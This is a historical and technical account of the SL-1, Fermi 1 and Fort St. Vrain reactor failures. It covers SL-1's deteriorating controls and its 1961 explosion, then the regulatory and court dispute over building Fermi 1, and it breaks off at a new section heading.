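# Prototype and demonstration reactor failures: SL-1, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain

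## How a reactor is held in check, and what first units were built to show

SL-1, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain were three American nuclear reactors, each an early unit of its kind, that failed in ways their designers had not foreseen. SL-1, a small Army power plant in the Idaho desert, exploded on 3 January 1961 and killed the three men working on it. Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor on Lake Erie south of Detroit, melted part of its fuel on 5 October 1966, after something blocked the flow of coolant into the core. At Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado, water leaked into the helium for most of the plant's life, and the owner closed it in 1989. Before each reactor started up, engineers wrote a safety analysis, known in the 1950s as a hazards report, which set out what could go wrong and why the plant would withstand it. This report describes what running the three reactors showed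 that those analyses had not.

### The chain reaction and what restrains it

A reactor makes heat by splitting atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks in two and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape from the core, and steel or coolant absorbs others. If on average exactly one of them splits another nucleus, the power holds steady and the reactor is critical. Engineers write that average as *k*, and define reactivity as (*k* − 1)/*k*. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

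A new core needs a large reserve of reactivity because the fuel burns away and the fragments of split nuclei absorb neutrons. In the Army's first power reactor, the APPR-1, a fresh cold core had a *k* about 10 per cent above what it needed, according to Alco Products' *Hazards Summary Report for the Army Package Power Reactor* (1955). Control rods offset this excess with boron or cadmium, which absorb neutrons. Operators draw the rods out of the core to raise the power. Designers often add a burnable poison, a neutron absorber that disappears gradually along with the fuel. The shutdown margin is how far the reactor is below critical with its rods in.

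A reactor can be controlled because some neutrons appear after the fission that produces them. About 0.7 per cent are delayed neutrons, which the fission fragments emit as they decay, from a fraction of a second to a minute or so later. The rest are prompt neutrons, released at the instant of fission. In a water-cooled core a neutron lives for well under a thousandth of a second, so if all neutrons were prompt, even a slight excess of reactivity would multiply the power faster than a person or a motor could respond. As long as the chain reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going, the power changes slowly enough for operators to follow. Once reactivity exceeds the delayed share, the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves. The reactor is then prompt critical, and its power multiplies within milliseconds, at a rate that depends on the size of the excess and the lifetime of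 a neutron. The reserve of reactivity in the APPR-1's fresh core was more than ten times the amount needed to make it prompt critical, and the absorbers kept it from reaching that state.

In an emergency, all the control rods go into the core at once, which is called a scram. Alco's rods fell at most 22 inches with an acceleration of 24.4 feet per second per second, so a full drop took about four tenths of a second. That is fast enough for most faults but far too slow to stop a prompt-critical surge. Engineers had measured such a surge in the summer of 1954 at the federal reactor testing station in Idaho, when they shot a control rod out of BORAX-I, a small experimental water reactor. Dietrich reported that the power grew with a period of 2.6 milliseconds, which means it rose tenfold every six milliseconds.

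Only feedback can act in time to limit a sudden rise in power. In a water-cooled reactor the water also slows the neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. Heat thins the water and boiling drives it out of the core, so a rise in power tends to stop itself. The BORAX-I tests were run to find out how far a reactor could protect itself in this way against sudden additions of reactivity. The reactor survived the milder tests, and the last one destroyed it, as the experimenters intended. The self-protection worked only up to a limit, because heat has to pass from the fuel into the water before the water can thin or boil. SL-1's designers drew on the BORAX experiments.

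Fermi 1 ran on fast neutrons, with nothing in the core to slow them. Its fuel was rich enough in uranium-235 that small movements mattered, and reactivity can rise in such a core if melted fuel slumps together. At Fort St. Vrain, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, and the helium did little except carry heat.

A reactor keeps producing heat after a scram stops fission, because the fission fragments go on decaying. In the first moments after shutdown they give off 6 or 7 per cent of the power the reactor had been making, which is more than 50 megawatts for a plant the size of Fort St. Vrain. This falls to about 1 per cent after a few hours. Coolant must therefore keep flowing through every part of the core. The fuel in a single channel can melt if too little coolant reaches it, even when the rest of the core is cool.

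### The worst believable accident

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then owned every American reactor, set up a committee of experts under the physicist Edward Teller to judge reactor hazards. Teller thought that reactor developers could not learn by trial and error, as other industries did, because one error near a city might endanger everyone in it. The committee therefore tested designs on paper. It asked each design team to imagine the worst possible accident and to provide equipment that would prevent it. The members then tried to think of something worse. If they found a plausible accident that the designers had not considered, they judged the analysis inadequate.

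The first engineer on the committee disliked this. He told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience, not theory, and he resigned after the first meeting, though he cited the pressure of other work. His objection was reasonable, but the committee had hardly any experience to go on. By 1951 the AEC had turned the exercise into a standard document, the hazards report. Oak Ridge National Laboratory began one of its own by noting that the Commission had to approve such a report before a new reactor could run. The designers had to describe the plant and its site, list the known hazards with the calculations behind them, and estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release.

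Alco's report on the APPR-1 illustrates this reasoning. The site was Fort Belvoir, Virginia, within twenty miles of nearly all of metropolitan Washington's 1.46 million people. Alco supposed that the reactor kept running at its full 10 megawatts while an extremely unlikely series of failures let the water in both of its circuits heat to boiling point, and that something then burst. The water would flash into steam and release 7.4 million BTU, about as much heat as the reactor made in thirteen minutes. Alco called this the maximum credible accident. To contain it, the company specified a steel shell seven eighths of an inch thick, 60 feet high and 32 feet across, with two feet of reinforced concrete inside to stop flying debris. Alco could see no way for the shell to break except by sabotage or bombing, but it still worked out the consequences for the surrounding area.

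The method is attractive because it needs no probabilities. If the shell can hold the worst accident, it can hold any milder one, however likely each may be. Nobody had reliable probabilities anyway. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage if every safeguard failed. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

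The weak point is the word "credible", because somebody has to think of an accident before anyone can calculate it, and somebody has to decide which ones to leave out. It also matters what the energy is compared with. Alco considered sudden surges of power and found the energy in any of them insignificant beside the heat stored in the water. This was reasonable as a statement about the shell, but calculating what the building can hold protects only the people outside it. The surge that destroyed SL-1 released about 130 megajoules, less than 2 per cent of the energy in Alco's worst case. It killed three men because they were standing on or beside the reactor when the energy came out, in a few thousandths of a second.

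SL-1 had its own hazards report, Argonne National Laboratory's 108-page *Hazard Summary Report on the Argonne Low Power Reactor (ALPR)* (1958), which uses the reactor's original name. It covers the design, the site, normal and emergency operating procedures, and overall safety. The report is dated November 1958, but the AEC's hazards staff and its outside safety committee had reviewed the reactor in February, presumably from a draft, and approved it for powers up to 3 megawatts. Those dates come from the AEC investigators' report on the explosion, which Congress published as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *SL-1 Accident* (1961). The investigators also noted that SL-1's building was not designed to be leak-tight. The public was protected mostly by the reactor's remote site in the Idaho desert, rather than by a steel shell like the one used near Washington.

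### Experiment, prototype, demonstration plant

How much a failure matters depends partly on what the reactor was for. BORAX-I was an experiment to learn how such a reactor behaves, and destroying it gave its builders an answer. A prototype is built to test a design before other units are made. A demonstration reactor has to show that a design can produce power commercially, so it must run for years at a tolerable cost. But a prototype or a demonstration reactor can also be first-of-a-kind, meaning the first unit of its design, with no operating record.

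SL-1 was a prototype in the Army Nuclear Power Program, a joint effort of the AEC and the Department of Defense. The Army wanted small reactors for places where fuel oil is hard to deliver, above all the radar stations north of the Arctic Circle used to watch for Soviet bombers. The APPR-1 came first, and Meem (1957) describes its careful start. Alco tested the shell for leaks, ran the plant at full temperature and pressure with dummy fuel in March 1957, brought the reactor critical on 8 April and was generating electricity a week later.

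The Army needed a simpler plant for the smaller radar stations, and in 1955 the AEC gave the job to Argonne, its main reactor laboratory. Every reactor component had to be transportable by air, fit into a package of 7.5 by 9 by 20 feet and weigh no more than 20,000 pounds. Local gravel would serve as radiation shielding. One load of fuel was to last about three years, and the plant was to need very little supervision. Argonne finished its own tests with a 500-hour run in December 1958 and handed SL-1 over to a contractor, Combustion Engineering, in February 1959.

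The SL-1 prototype was meant to test its crew as well as its reactor. It trained servicemen, and servicemen ran it around the clock. The AEC's Idaho office and its Army Reactors office opposed having civilian supervisors on the night shift for routine work. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy print, they believed extra supervision would defeat part of the purpose, which was to see how the plant ran with military personnel alone. A trial without expert supervision is the only way to learn whether a plant can do without it, but it also removes the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

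Fermi 1 came out of a different scheme, the Power Reactor Demonstration Program. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, and in January 1955 the AEC invited them to propose some. It offered no construction subsidy, but it would consider waiving its charges for the loan of nuclear fuel for up to seven years, buying the nuclear material the reactors produced, and doing or supporting research. The owners paid for the plants and bore any overrun, as the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace III* explains. *Power Reactor Demonstration Program*, an overview of the three rounds, places Fermi 1 in the first, along with a water-cooled plant in Massachusetts and another sodium-cooled one in Nebraska. The AEC wanted to try a range of designs and sizes. It also licensed the plants it was promoting, and the law let it treat them as research facilities,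 on easier terms than ordinary commercial plants.

Fort St. Vrain followed about a decade later. The proposal dates from March 1965 and the licence application from October 1966. The only earlier American power reactor of the same general type was Peach Bottom Unit 1, a demonstration plant in Pennsylvania. Fort St. Vrain was meant to show that helium cooling would work at a size a power company could use, and its owner, Public Service Company of Colorado, also needed the electricity.

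The three reactors differed in size by a factor of nearly 300. The powers in the table are design figures.

| | SL-1 | Fermi 1 | Fort St. Vrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prototype for remote military sites; crew training | Demonstration of a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns | Demonstration of a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor |
| Coolant | Boiling water | Liquid sodium | Helium |
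| Thermal power | 3 MW | 430 MW | 842 MW |
| Electrical power | 0.3 MW, plus 0.4 MW for heating | About 150 MW | 330 MW |
| Dates | First critical August 1958; exploded January 1961 | First critical August 1963; fuel melted October 1966; ran again from July 1970 to November 1972 | Construction began September 1968; commercial power from July 1979; closed 1989 |
| Outcome | Three dead; reactor destroyed | Part of the fuel melted; no release outside the containment building; repaired, later closed | Repeated shutdowns from water and corrosion; closed early as uneconomic |

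## SL-1: a reactor that was deteriorating before the accident

Argonne designed SL-1 for the Arctic radar stations of the Distant Early Warning Line. *Design of the Argonne Low Power Reactor (ALPR)* (Grant, Hamer and colleagues, 1961) includes a picture of where such a plant would stand. The Idaho prototype imitated Arctic conditions closely, and even had dummy piles under the building, as if it stood on permafrost. *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (Tardiff, 1962) describes the building as a steel cylinder 38½ feet across and 48 feet high, made mostly of quarter-inch plate, with ordinary doors. The reactor vessel sat in the lower third of the building, surrounded by gravel. Its lid came up to the operating floor, beside the turbine, so anyone who worked on the control rods stood directly over the core.

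### A small core with one dominant rod

Argonne built the core frame to hold 59 fuel assemblies and nine control rods. Low-power experiments then showed that 40 assemblies and five rods would give 3 megawatts for three years. Argonne left the other places empty because a smaller core was cheaper to fly to the Arctic. Rod No. 9 stood in the centre, surrounded by the other four cross-shaped cadmium rods.

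Neutrons are most plentiful in the middle of a core, and in a small core a central rod controls a large share of the fuel. Combustion Engineering, which ran the plant from February 1959, later estimated the central rod's worth at about 5.3 per cent in reactivity, against about 1.5 per cent for one of the outer rods. The first figure is rough because the company measured only the first 12 inches of the rod's travel and extrapolated the rest. It also calculated that the new core, cold and with all five rods in, had a *k* of about 0.957, which is a shutdown margin of 4.5 per cent. The central rod was worth more than this margin, so pulling it out could make the reactor critical with the other four rods fully in, which a later design rule prohibited. Measurements early in the core's life put the critical point at 19.2 inches of withdrawal. Tardiff, a captain in the AEC's Division of Reactor Development,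 attributes the central rod's "abnormally large" worth to the deliberate effort to keep the core small.

### The boron strips

SL-1 relied on both control rods and boron, a burnable poison, to limit the core's reactivity. Fresh fuel gave about 15 per cent excess reactivity. The boron was meant to cancel 11.2 percentage points of this, leaving 3 to 4 for the rods to control while the plant ran. Combustion Engineering calculated that without any boron, the cold reactor would be 3.2 per cent above critical even with every rod inserted.

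Argonne first tried to mix the boron into the fuel and failed. It then copied a method from the BORAX-III reactor and welded thin strips of aluminium and boron to the sides of the fuel assemblies. This let the physicists change the amount of boron during the final low-power tests. But the aluminium skin on each strip was only two thousandths of an inch thick, and the makers cut the strips from larger sheets, which left the boron-bearing metal bare along the edges. All 40 assemblies carried a full-length strip, and the 16 in the centre also carried a half-length strip.

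Operators found the first sign of deterioration in August 1959, after the reactor had run for the equivalent of about 67 days at full power. They had opened it to check the fuel for swelling, which worried them more than the strips did. The fuel was sound, but the strips were bowing outwards between their welds.

The second sign was the position of the control rods, which at steady power indicates how much spare reactivity the core has. The designers expected the rods to move slowly inwards for a time, level off, then move out as the fuel burned away. From late 1959 the rods moved inwards faster than predicted, and by the summer of 1960 they were close to three inches further in than expected. This meant the core was gaining more reactivity than planned. At first this did not surprise Combustion Engineering, which knew that its prediction came from a simple calculation.

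In August 1960 the operators opened the reactor again. The strips had bowed so far that they wedged the assemblies together, and one of the central assemblies took great force to remove. One strip protruded 0.17 inches from its assembly. Another assembly had lost both its strips, and the crew recovered pieces of them from the core.

Nobody ever established how much boron had been lost. The encyclopedia article *SL 1* gives the company's estimate as about 18 per cent. The company's own later analysis casts doubt on any such figure, because a 10 per cent error in estimating how much the boron in a strip shields itself from neutrons would account for more than half of the unexplained rod movement. Engineers could not determine the loss from the wreckage either. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) lists identifiable strips, heavily corroded and brittle, that made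 up 55.6 per cent of the original weight. Other fragments in the debris were not weighed, and the engineers could not distinguish what had flaked off in service from what the explosion had torn away.

The loss of shutdown margin is easier to follow because the crew could measure how far the central rod had to come out before the cold reactor went critical. That distance fell from 19.2 inches to 16.1 inches in February 1960 and 14.3 inches in September. The water was slightly warmer in September, so these figures, if anything, understate the fall.

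In mid-November 1960 Combustion Engineering put cadmium strips into two of the empty rod slots. The company estimated their worth at 0.8 per cent from the way the rods moved afterwards, and at 1.1 per cent by calculation. The cadmium must have raised the critical point of the central rod, but nobody measured by how much. Later estimates of the critical point on the night of the accident range from 14 inches, the low end of the AEC investigators' range, to 18.1 inches, which Combustion Engineering obtained from Argonne's original calibration. General Electric estimated 16.7 inches. All are below the starting value. By Combustion Engineering's figures, raising the rod about two inches past the critical point would make the reactor prompt critical.

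### Rods that stuck, and a higher power

A motor moved each rod through a clutch, a pinion gear and a toothed rack. In a scram, the clutch disengaged and the rod fell under its own weight, turning the gear. The gear's shaft passed through the wall of the pressure housing, where a tight seal rubbed against it and corrosion products from the water collected. If a rod stuck, the motor could drive it down.

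Tardiff reports about 4,300 rod movements in the operating logs, of which 84 went wrong. In 46 cases a rod did not fall freely in a scram and the motor had to drive it in. In others, the rod fell too slowly or would not come out for a start-up. A 2 per cent failure rate is worrying for a safety device, and 33 of the 84 faults came in November and December 1960. Tardiff gives no monthly count of movements, so heavier use may explain part of the rise. On 19 December, four days before the last shutdown, the crew used a pipe wrench to help withdraw two rods.

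Dirt in the seals explained a few of these faults, but most remained unexplained. One suspicion was that the bowed strips were pushing the fuel against the shrouds, the perforated channels in which the rods slid. A rod's blade had only 0.14 inches of clearance on each side. One chief operator believed the channels had narrowed, and a dummy rod had gone into one only after someone cut several inches off its end.

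Combustion Engineering disagreed that the doubled strips were the main cause of sticking. Rods mostly stuck above 15 inches, whereas the doubled strips lay below 13 inches. A rod that stuck would usually drop normally on the next attempt. The central rod, which had doubled strips all round it, had the best record. In its last six months it scrammed 130 times and hesitated once, on 28 November. These are good arguments against the strips as the general cause of sticking, but the strips may still have caused an occasional jam.

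While these faults were accumulating, the company raised the reactor's power in steps from 3 megawatts to 4.7 in early November because it needed more steam to test a condenser for the next Army plant. On 23 November the power began to swing by about a megawatt, and then by more than the recorder could show. The automatic scram was set at 5.7 megawatts, but each peak passed too quickly to trip it, and the power probably reached 6 to 8 megawatts before the reactor shut down. The company found no damage and no change in reactivity. It kept running the reactor at 4.7 megawatts with the central rod low and the outer rods fully out, which made the swings smaller.

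### Lifting a rod by hand

To inspect fuel or put instruments in the core, the crew had to take the control rod drives off the reactor lid, leaving only the top of each rack sticking up through its opening. To put a drive back, they lowered a shield plug over the rack and bolted the gear support and a spring housing on top. The rack needed a nut and washer at its upper end to rest on the spring and absorb the shock of a scram. But that end was a few inches down inside the housing, and no motor could raise it while the drive was in pieces. One man therefore screwed a lifting tool onto the rack and pulled the rod up by hand while another attached a C-clamp to hold it. They fitted the nut and washer, lifted the rod again to free the clamp, and lowered it onto the spring.

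Operators had explicit orders not to lift a rod more than four inches, but nothing on the machine enforced this, and a man could pull the rod completely out of the core. The written instructions gave the four-inch limit in the steps for taking a drive apart and described assembly as the same steps in reverse. During assembly, however, the rod started nearly four inches lower because it was resting on its shroud instead of on the spring. Based on the plant's dimensions, the men had to raise it about 5.7 inches to fit the nut, so they could not follow the limit literally and had to judge the height by eye. Tardiff calculated that the normal lift was still at least 12 inches short of the critical point.

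The crews had done this many times, and everyone regarded it as routine. The written procedure contained no warning about the central rod, though Tardiff says that training covered the danger and that all the operators knew about it. The rules did not require a reactor engineer to be present or anyone to watch the instruments in the control room. On the night of the accident, most of the nuclear recorders were off.

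### Who knew, and who was supposed to act

Argonne National Laboratory's 1958 hazards report also covered the physics of the core. The design calculations, as Tardiff summarises them, assumed that boron would leave the core only by absorbing neutrons, with about 10 of its 11.2 per cent burning up in four and a half years. They did not allow for strips corroding and falling off. For lifting rods by hand, the crews worked from an Army training manual, written because the manufacturer's manual was not available.

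Tardiff counts only two truly independent reviews of the whole plant. The AEC's licensing staff and its outside safety committee carried out the first before start-up, and a separate group within Combustion Engineering carried out the second when the company took over. Both took place before anyone had seen a strip bowing. Inspectors came often after that, but they specialized in radiation protection and industrial safety, and the formal teams included no reactor engineers.

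The licensing staff and the safety committee had no further duty to look at SL-1 unless the AEC's Idaho office reported a significant change. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy print, in late 1960 the office refused a proposal to run the reactor at 8.5 megawatts because of the radiation levels, but allowed 4.7 because it did not consider this a significant change. That let the operator exceed the 3 megawatts originally approved by more than half, in a core that had just lost an unknown amount of its poison.

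Little information about the rod problems left the site. The operators had had trouble with the drives from the beginning and were used to it. They formally reported very few cases of sticking, and nobody told the AEC that the faults were becoming more frequent. By contrast, Combustion Engineering studied the loss of boron intensively in September and October 1960. Its report recommended that the company stop the routine fuel inspections and keep the reactor running. Tardiff later found no information that the boron strips had worsened in November and December, but if the company had stopped the inspections as recommended, any worsening could have gone unnoticed.

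The AEC's Board of Investigation concluded in May 1961 that both the contractor and the operating side of the AEC had known of all these deficiencies. It judged that the core and control system had deteriorated so far that a "prudent operator" would not have continued without a thorough review to make sure the danger was no greater than the original hazards report had contemplated. The Board placed the immediate responsibility on Combustion Engineering. It also held the Idaho office, which supervised the contract, and the Division of Reactor Development, which supervised that office, responsible to the extent that the company's performance had contributed to the accident. It absolved the military crew as a body because they were trained for routine shifts but not to judge reactor physics, and the company was supposed to supply that expertise. Unions at the Idaho site complained in a letter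 to Senator Henry Dworshak that the reactor had kept running with sticking rods (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024).

### Which defects the investigators linked to the accident

The Board's working hypothesis was that, while the three men were reassembling the rod drives on 3 January, one of them had pulled the central rod much too far, perhaps because the rod stuck and then came free while he was pulling hard on it. The Board judged every defect by whether it would have made such an accident more likely.

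The Board linked the boron loss to the accident because, with more shutdown margin, the same pull on the central rod might have been too short or too slow to cause a surge. It did not think the loss could have set off the explosion by itself. It reasoned that even with no margin, reactivity could have risen fast enough only if something in the core broke suddenly or the central rod moved. *AEC's Pittman Reports on the SL-1 Accident*, an article in the trade journal *Nucleonics*, left open the possibility that the boron loss alone caused the explosion.

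The Board treated the sticking as two separate problems: friction in the seals and friction between blade and shroud. Only the second was relevant to the hypothesis that the central rod had jammed, and the Board thought it "not unlikely" that bowed strips had caused some of it. If so, the old trouble with the seals may have hidden the new problem, since operators who were used to sticking rods had no reason to look for a second cause. The evidence that the central rod jammed is thin, however. One operator had done the hand operation about 300 times and another 250, and neither had felt a rod stick. General Electric's tests weakened the case further by showing that a man could lift the rod fast enough to cause the accident without using his full strength.

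Investigators also found surface cracks in the steel racks, but no sign that the cracks had caused a rack to fail before the explosion. Tardiff went further than the Board and wrote that no evidence directly linked any known defect to the accident. That is literally true, though he worked for one of the offices that the Board had held partly responsible.

The Board was most definite about the lack of a firm limit on how far or how fast a man could lift the central rod. It said the accident it had in mind "could not have occurred" if a mechanical stop or an operating procedure had imposed one. This fault was unrelated to deterioration, because SL-1 had lacked such a limit since it started up, when its boron was intact and its rods were new.

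## Fermi 1: the dispute over building before testing

The AEC's outside safety committee heard little more about SL-1 after approving its design, but it raised doubts about Fermi 1 in writing two months before construction began. The AEC let the company build the reactor anyway, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. The question was whether a developer has to show that a reactor is safe before building it or only before running it.

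### Why a breeder, and why sodium

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, another reactor fuel. A breeder reactor makes at least as much new fuel as it uses. In the early 1950s many engineers thought uranium was scarce, so breeders strongly appealed to them. Walter Zinn, who directed Argonne, believed that only breeders would compete with coal and oil in the long run. Walker Cisler, president of the Detroit Edison power company, organised a group of utilities and manufacturers to design a breeder. He also headed the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), which was to own and run it.

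Each fission in a breeder has to supply one neutron to continue the chain reaction and at least one more to make new fuel, which leaves few to waste. Fissions caused by fast neutrons yield more spare neutrons, so Fermi 1's designers chose not to slow them. Most fissions at Fermi 1 came from neutrons moving at several thousand miles per second, compared with about one mile per second in a water reactor. But fast neutrons are less likely to split uranium-235, so the fuel has to be rich in uranium-235 and tightly packed. The core of EBR-I, Argonne's small experimental breeder in Idaho, was about the size of a football. At Fermi 1, a blanket of uranium-238 surrounded the core and caught escaping neutrons.

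A compact core produces a lot of heat in a small space, and the coolant has to remove it without slowing the neutrons as water would. Liquid sodium slows them much less, carries heat very well and stays liquid up to about 880°C, so the plant can run hot at low pressure. But sodium burns in air, reacts violently with water and becomes radioactive in the core. PRDC's designers put a second sodium loop between the reactor and the steam generators, so that a steam generator leak would expose only non-radioactive sodium to water.

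Fermi 1 had no water in its core, so it also lacked the feedback that restrained a reactor like SL-1. It had to rely on other effects, such as the expansion of hot fuel and sodium, which lets more neutrons escape. Engineers summarise these effects in a temperature coefficient, the change in reactivity for each degree of heating. A rise in power tends to die out if the coefficient is negative and to grow if it is positive. One part of the coefficient, the Doppler coefficient, comes from the thermal motion of the fuel's atoms, which changes how many neutrons they absorb.

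### The EBR-I melt

EBR-I had generated electricity since December 1951. Experiments in 1954 and 1955 showed that its temperature coefficient was positive under some conditions, and calculations suggested that the Doppler coefficient might be too. On 29 November 1955 Argonne's staff ran a further test, knowing that the fuel might melt. They raised the power with the coolant flow drastically reduced. According to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of its site, they planned to scram the reactor at 1,500 kilowatts, or when the fission rate was doubling every second. An assistant misunderstood the order and drove in a slow control rod instead of a fast one. A colleague quickly pressed the right button, but the whole event took only about two seconds, and the fuel had already begun to melt.

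*The EBR-I Meltdown* (Kittel, Novick and Buchanan, 1957) described what Argonne found when it took the core apart. Between 40 and 50 per cent had melted, at temperatures of roughly 850 to 1,400°C. Molten fuel had run five inches up and three inches down between the blanket rods. Much of it had set as a porous mass, in places only about an eighth as dense as solid uranium, possibly because trapped coolant had boiled inside it. This was mildly encouraging, because fast-reactor designers most feared that melted fuel would collapse into a dense lump. But one football-sized core was poor evidence for how a much larger one would melt.

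Argonne eventually traced the positive feedback to the fuel rods. Each rod was clamped at both ends and hotter on one side, so it bowed towards the heat. This brought the uranium closer together and raised the reactivity. Touran (2022) describes an opposing effect, in which the plate holding the tops of the rods also warped as it warmed, spreading the rods apart and lowering the reactivity. If the fuel heated up before the plate did, the rods moved inward first. Later designers generally fixed the rods at the bottom and left the tops free, which avoids both movements.

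Bowing may not fully explain the surge. Lellouche (1975), in *The EBR-I Incident*, reanalysed the data and got a much better fit by assuming that the coolant's feedback was also positive late in the surge. In 1956 the cause was still unresolved. The AEC had not told the public about the melt, and the news leaked out only in April of that year, while AEC staff were considering PRDC's application to build Fermi 1.

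### What the committee advised

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's group, had been discussing the design with PRDC since March 1955. A three-man subcommittee under Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, was at first willing to accept the Lagoona Beach site without a remote prototype. Detroit was 29 miles to the north and Toledo about the same distance to the south. The full committee was more cautious, and in June 1955 it warned that the company's safety calculations needed experimental proof before anyone ran such a reactor so close to a populated area.

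The EBR-I melt came five months later, and the meetings that followed raised more open questions. In March 1956 Wayne Jens, a physicist on PRDC's team, described three hypothetical accidents to the subcommittee. In one, the sodium boiled out and the blanket squeezed the core, releasing as much energy as five tons of TNT. In another, part of the fuel melted, collected at the bottom of the vessel and went critical, and the rest of the core fell on top of it. Jens had not yet calculated how much energy this second accident would release.

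The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent its advice to the AEC on 6 June 1956. *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early reactor regulation, quotes the letter at length (Mazuzan and Walker, 1985). McCullough called the reactor "a greater step beyond the existing state of the art" than any other of similar power that industry had proposed. The committee had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor was unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that PRDC could run it there without danger to the public. The members also doubted that enough would be known by the planned start-up in 1959 or 1960.

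They said what they wanted to know:

- whether a positive temperature coefficient as large as EBR-I's could occur in the new design;
- whether the reactor's natural feedbacks were strong enough to stop a power rise before the fuel melted;
- whether falling pieces of a melted core could suddenly form a critical mass, and whether the containment building would hold if they did.

McCullough also urged the AEC to put more effort into EBR-II, a planned 15-megawatt successor to EBR-I. EBR-II was the only project that could provide operating experience with a comparable reactor before Fermi 1 started. If the experiments on containment did not reassure the committee, it wanted the AEC to turn EBR-II into a true prototype of Fermi 1.

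The letter was unanimous, but its supporters differed in how confident they were that the experiments would give the necessary assurance. Brooks, one of the optimists, put his confidence at about 95 per cent and said that some colleagues' was as low as 50.

Brooks nevertheless made the most far-reaching argument for a prototype, in a follow-up letter that summer. New technologies always bring serious surprises, he wrote, and many are "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can still affect safety. Experiment and theory could answer known questions one at a time, but a prototype was mainly for finding problems nobody had thought of. He added that singling out PRDC was probably wrong, because the same was true of every industrial reactor project.

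### The permit

The AEC's staff accepted most of this. They agreed that nobody could yet assure safe operation, and they described the step up from EBR-I as "of unprecedented magnitude". In July PRDC had promised to do many of the tests the committee wanted, and the staff expected these, together with the AEC's own research, to resolve the problems in time. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, told the commissioners that everyone agreed on what the known safety problems were but disagreed about how likely they were to be solved.

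On 1 August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one for a permit that let PRDC build the reactor but not run it. Commissioner Harold Vance said the AEC would not ordinarily issue a construction permit until it was satisfied that a reactor met reasonable safety requirements, but that waiting for that "might delay a very important program". Thomas Murray voted against the permit after McCullough confirmed that his views had not changed since June. A week later, however, McCullough told his committee that the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it clearly meant to tie its fast-reactor research to the project.

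The AEC's conduct still made it look as though the decision had been made before the review. PRDC had chosen 8 August for its ground-breaking ceremony more than a month before the committee met to review the application. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he intended to attend. Price had given PRDC a copy of the committee's letter in mid-June, yet in July the AEC refused one to the governor of Michigan and asked Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to keep its copy confidential. In October the AEC released the letter and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

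### The unions and the courts

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo, among them the United Automobile Workers, challenged the permit at the end of August. They supported nuclear power in general and wanted the federal government to build more reactors itself. Leading Democrats on the Joint Committee, whose bill for more federal reactors had just failed, encouraged the unions to step in. The unions' mixed motives don't affect the strength of their case, which rested largely on what the AEC's own advisers had written.

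The AEC held a hearing from January to August 1957, the first public examination of a nuclear plant's safety. Four members of the safeguards committee testified that they stood by the 1956 letter, though research had advanced since then. Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised PRDC, made the best technical argument for building first. He explained that engineers could vary a reactor's power in small, regular swings and measure how it responded. If the reactor would be unstable at 300 megawatts, tests at 50 to 100 megawatts would reveal it well in advance. Engineers could make those measurements only on the finished reactor. Manson Benedict, one of the committee's more cautious members, accepted the principle. But he wanted Argonne to find the cause of EBR-I's instability first, and someone to prove the method on other fast reactors.

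The AEC confirmed the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, while construction went on. The unions argued that so large an investment "always will generate irresistible pressure for its operation". PRDC had estimated the total cost at $43 million in 1957. The commissioners called the idea of such pressure absurd. They said PRDC had known from the start that it might never get an operating licence and was taking the financial risk "with its eyes wide open". This was a fair answer about the company's money, but the AEC also had a stake in the project. During the hearing, it had signed a contract to provide up to $4.45 million worth of research, advice and training, and to waive its charges for nuclear fuel.

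In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal. The majority held that the AEC had to make the same finding of safety before construction as before operation, and that it needed compelling reasons to put a reactor near so many people. The dissenting judge, Warren Burger, thought the AEC had to be free to go step by step where so much was uncertain. He refused to believe that the AEC would relax its standards to rescue investors.

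The Supreme Court reversed this ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The majority read the Atomic Energy Act as setting up a step-by-step procedure. The AEC needed only reasonable assurance that a plant of this general type could run safely at the site before it permitted construction, but it had to make a positive finding that the plant adequately protected the public before it licensed operation. Justice William Brennan reasoned that reactors were changing fast, and that problems that looked insuperable "may be solved tomorrow, perhaps in the very process of construction itself", as Mazuzan and Walker quote him. The Court declined to assume that the AEC would misuse its powers later, and it did not decide whether Fermi 1 was safe.

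Justice William Douglas thought that if the reactor was built before its safety was settled, the agency would end up approving it. In his dissent he wrote that "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He thought agency officials would feel this pressure too, because none of them would want to be responsible for a white elephant.

On paper, PRDC always had to prove its case before it could run the reactor, but Douglas expected that once the plant existed, the burden would in practice shift to whoever wanted to stop it. How much this matters depends on what is still unknown when building starts. Engineers can test a finished reactor for power oscillations while the AEC caps its power, but nobody can move it away from Detroit. The Court gave this problem little weight, holding that the AEC did not need compelling reasons to allow a reactor near a large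 population.

### Which worries the tests settled

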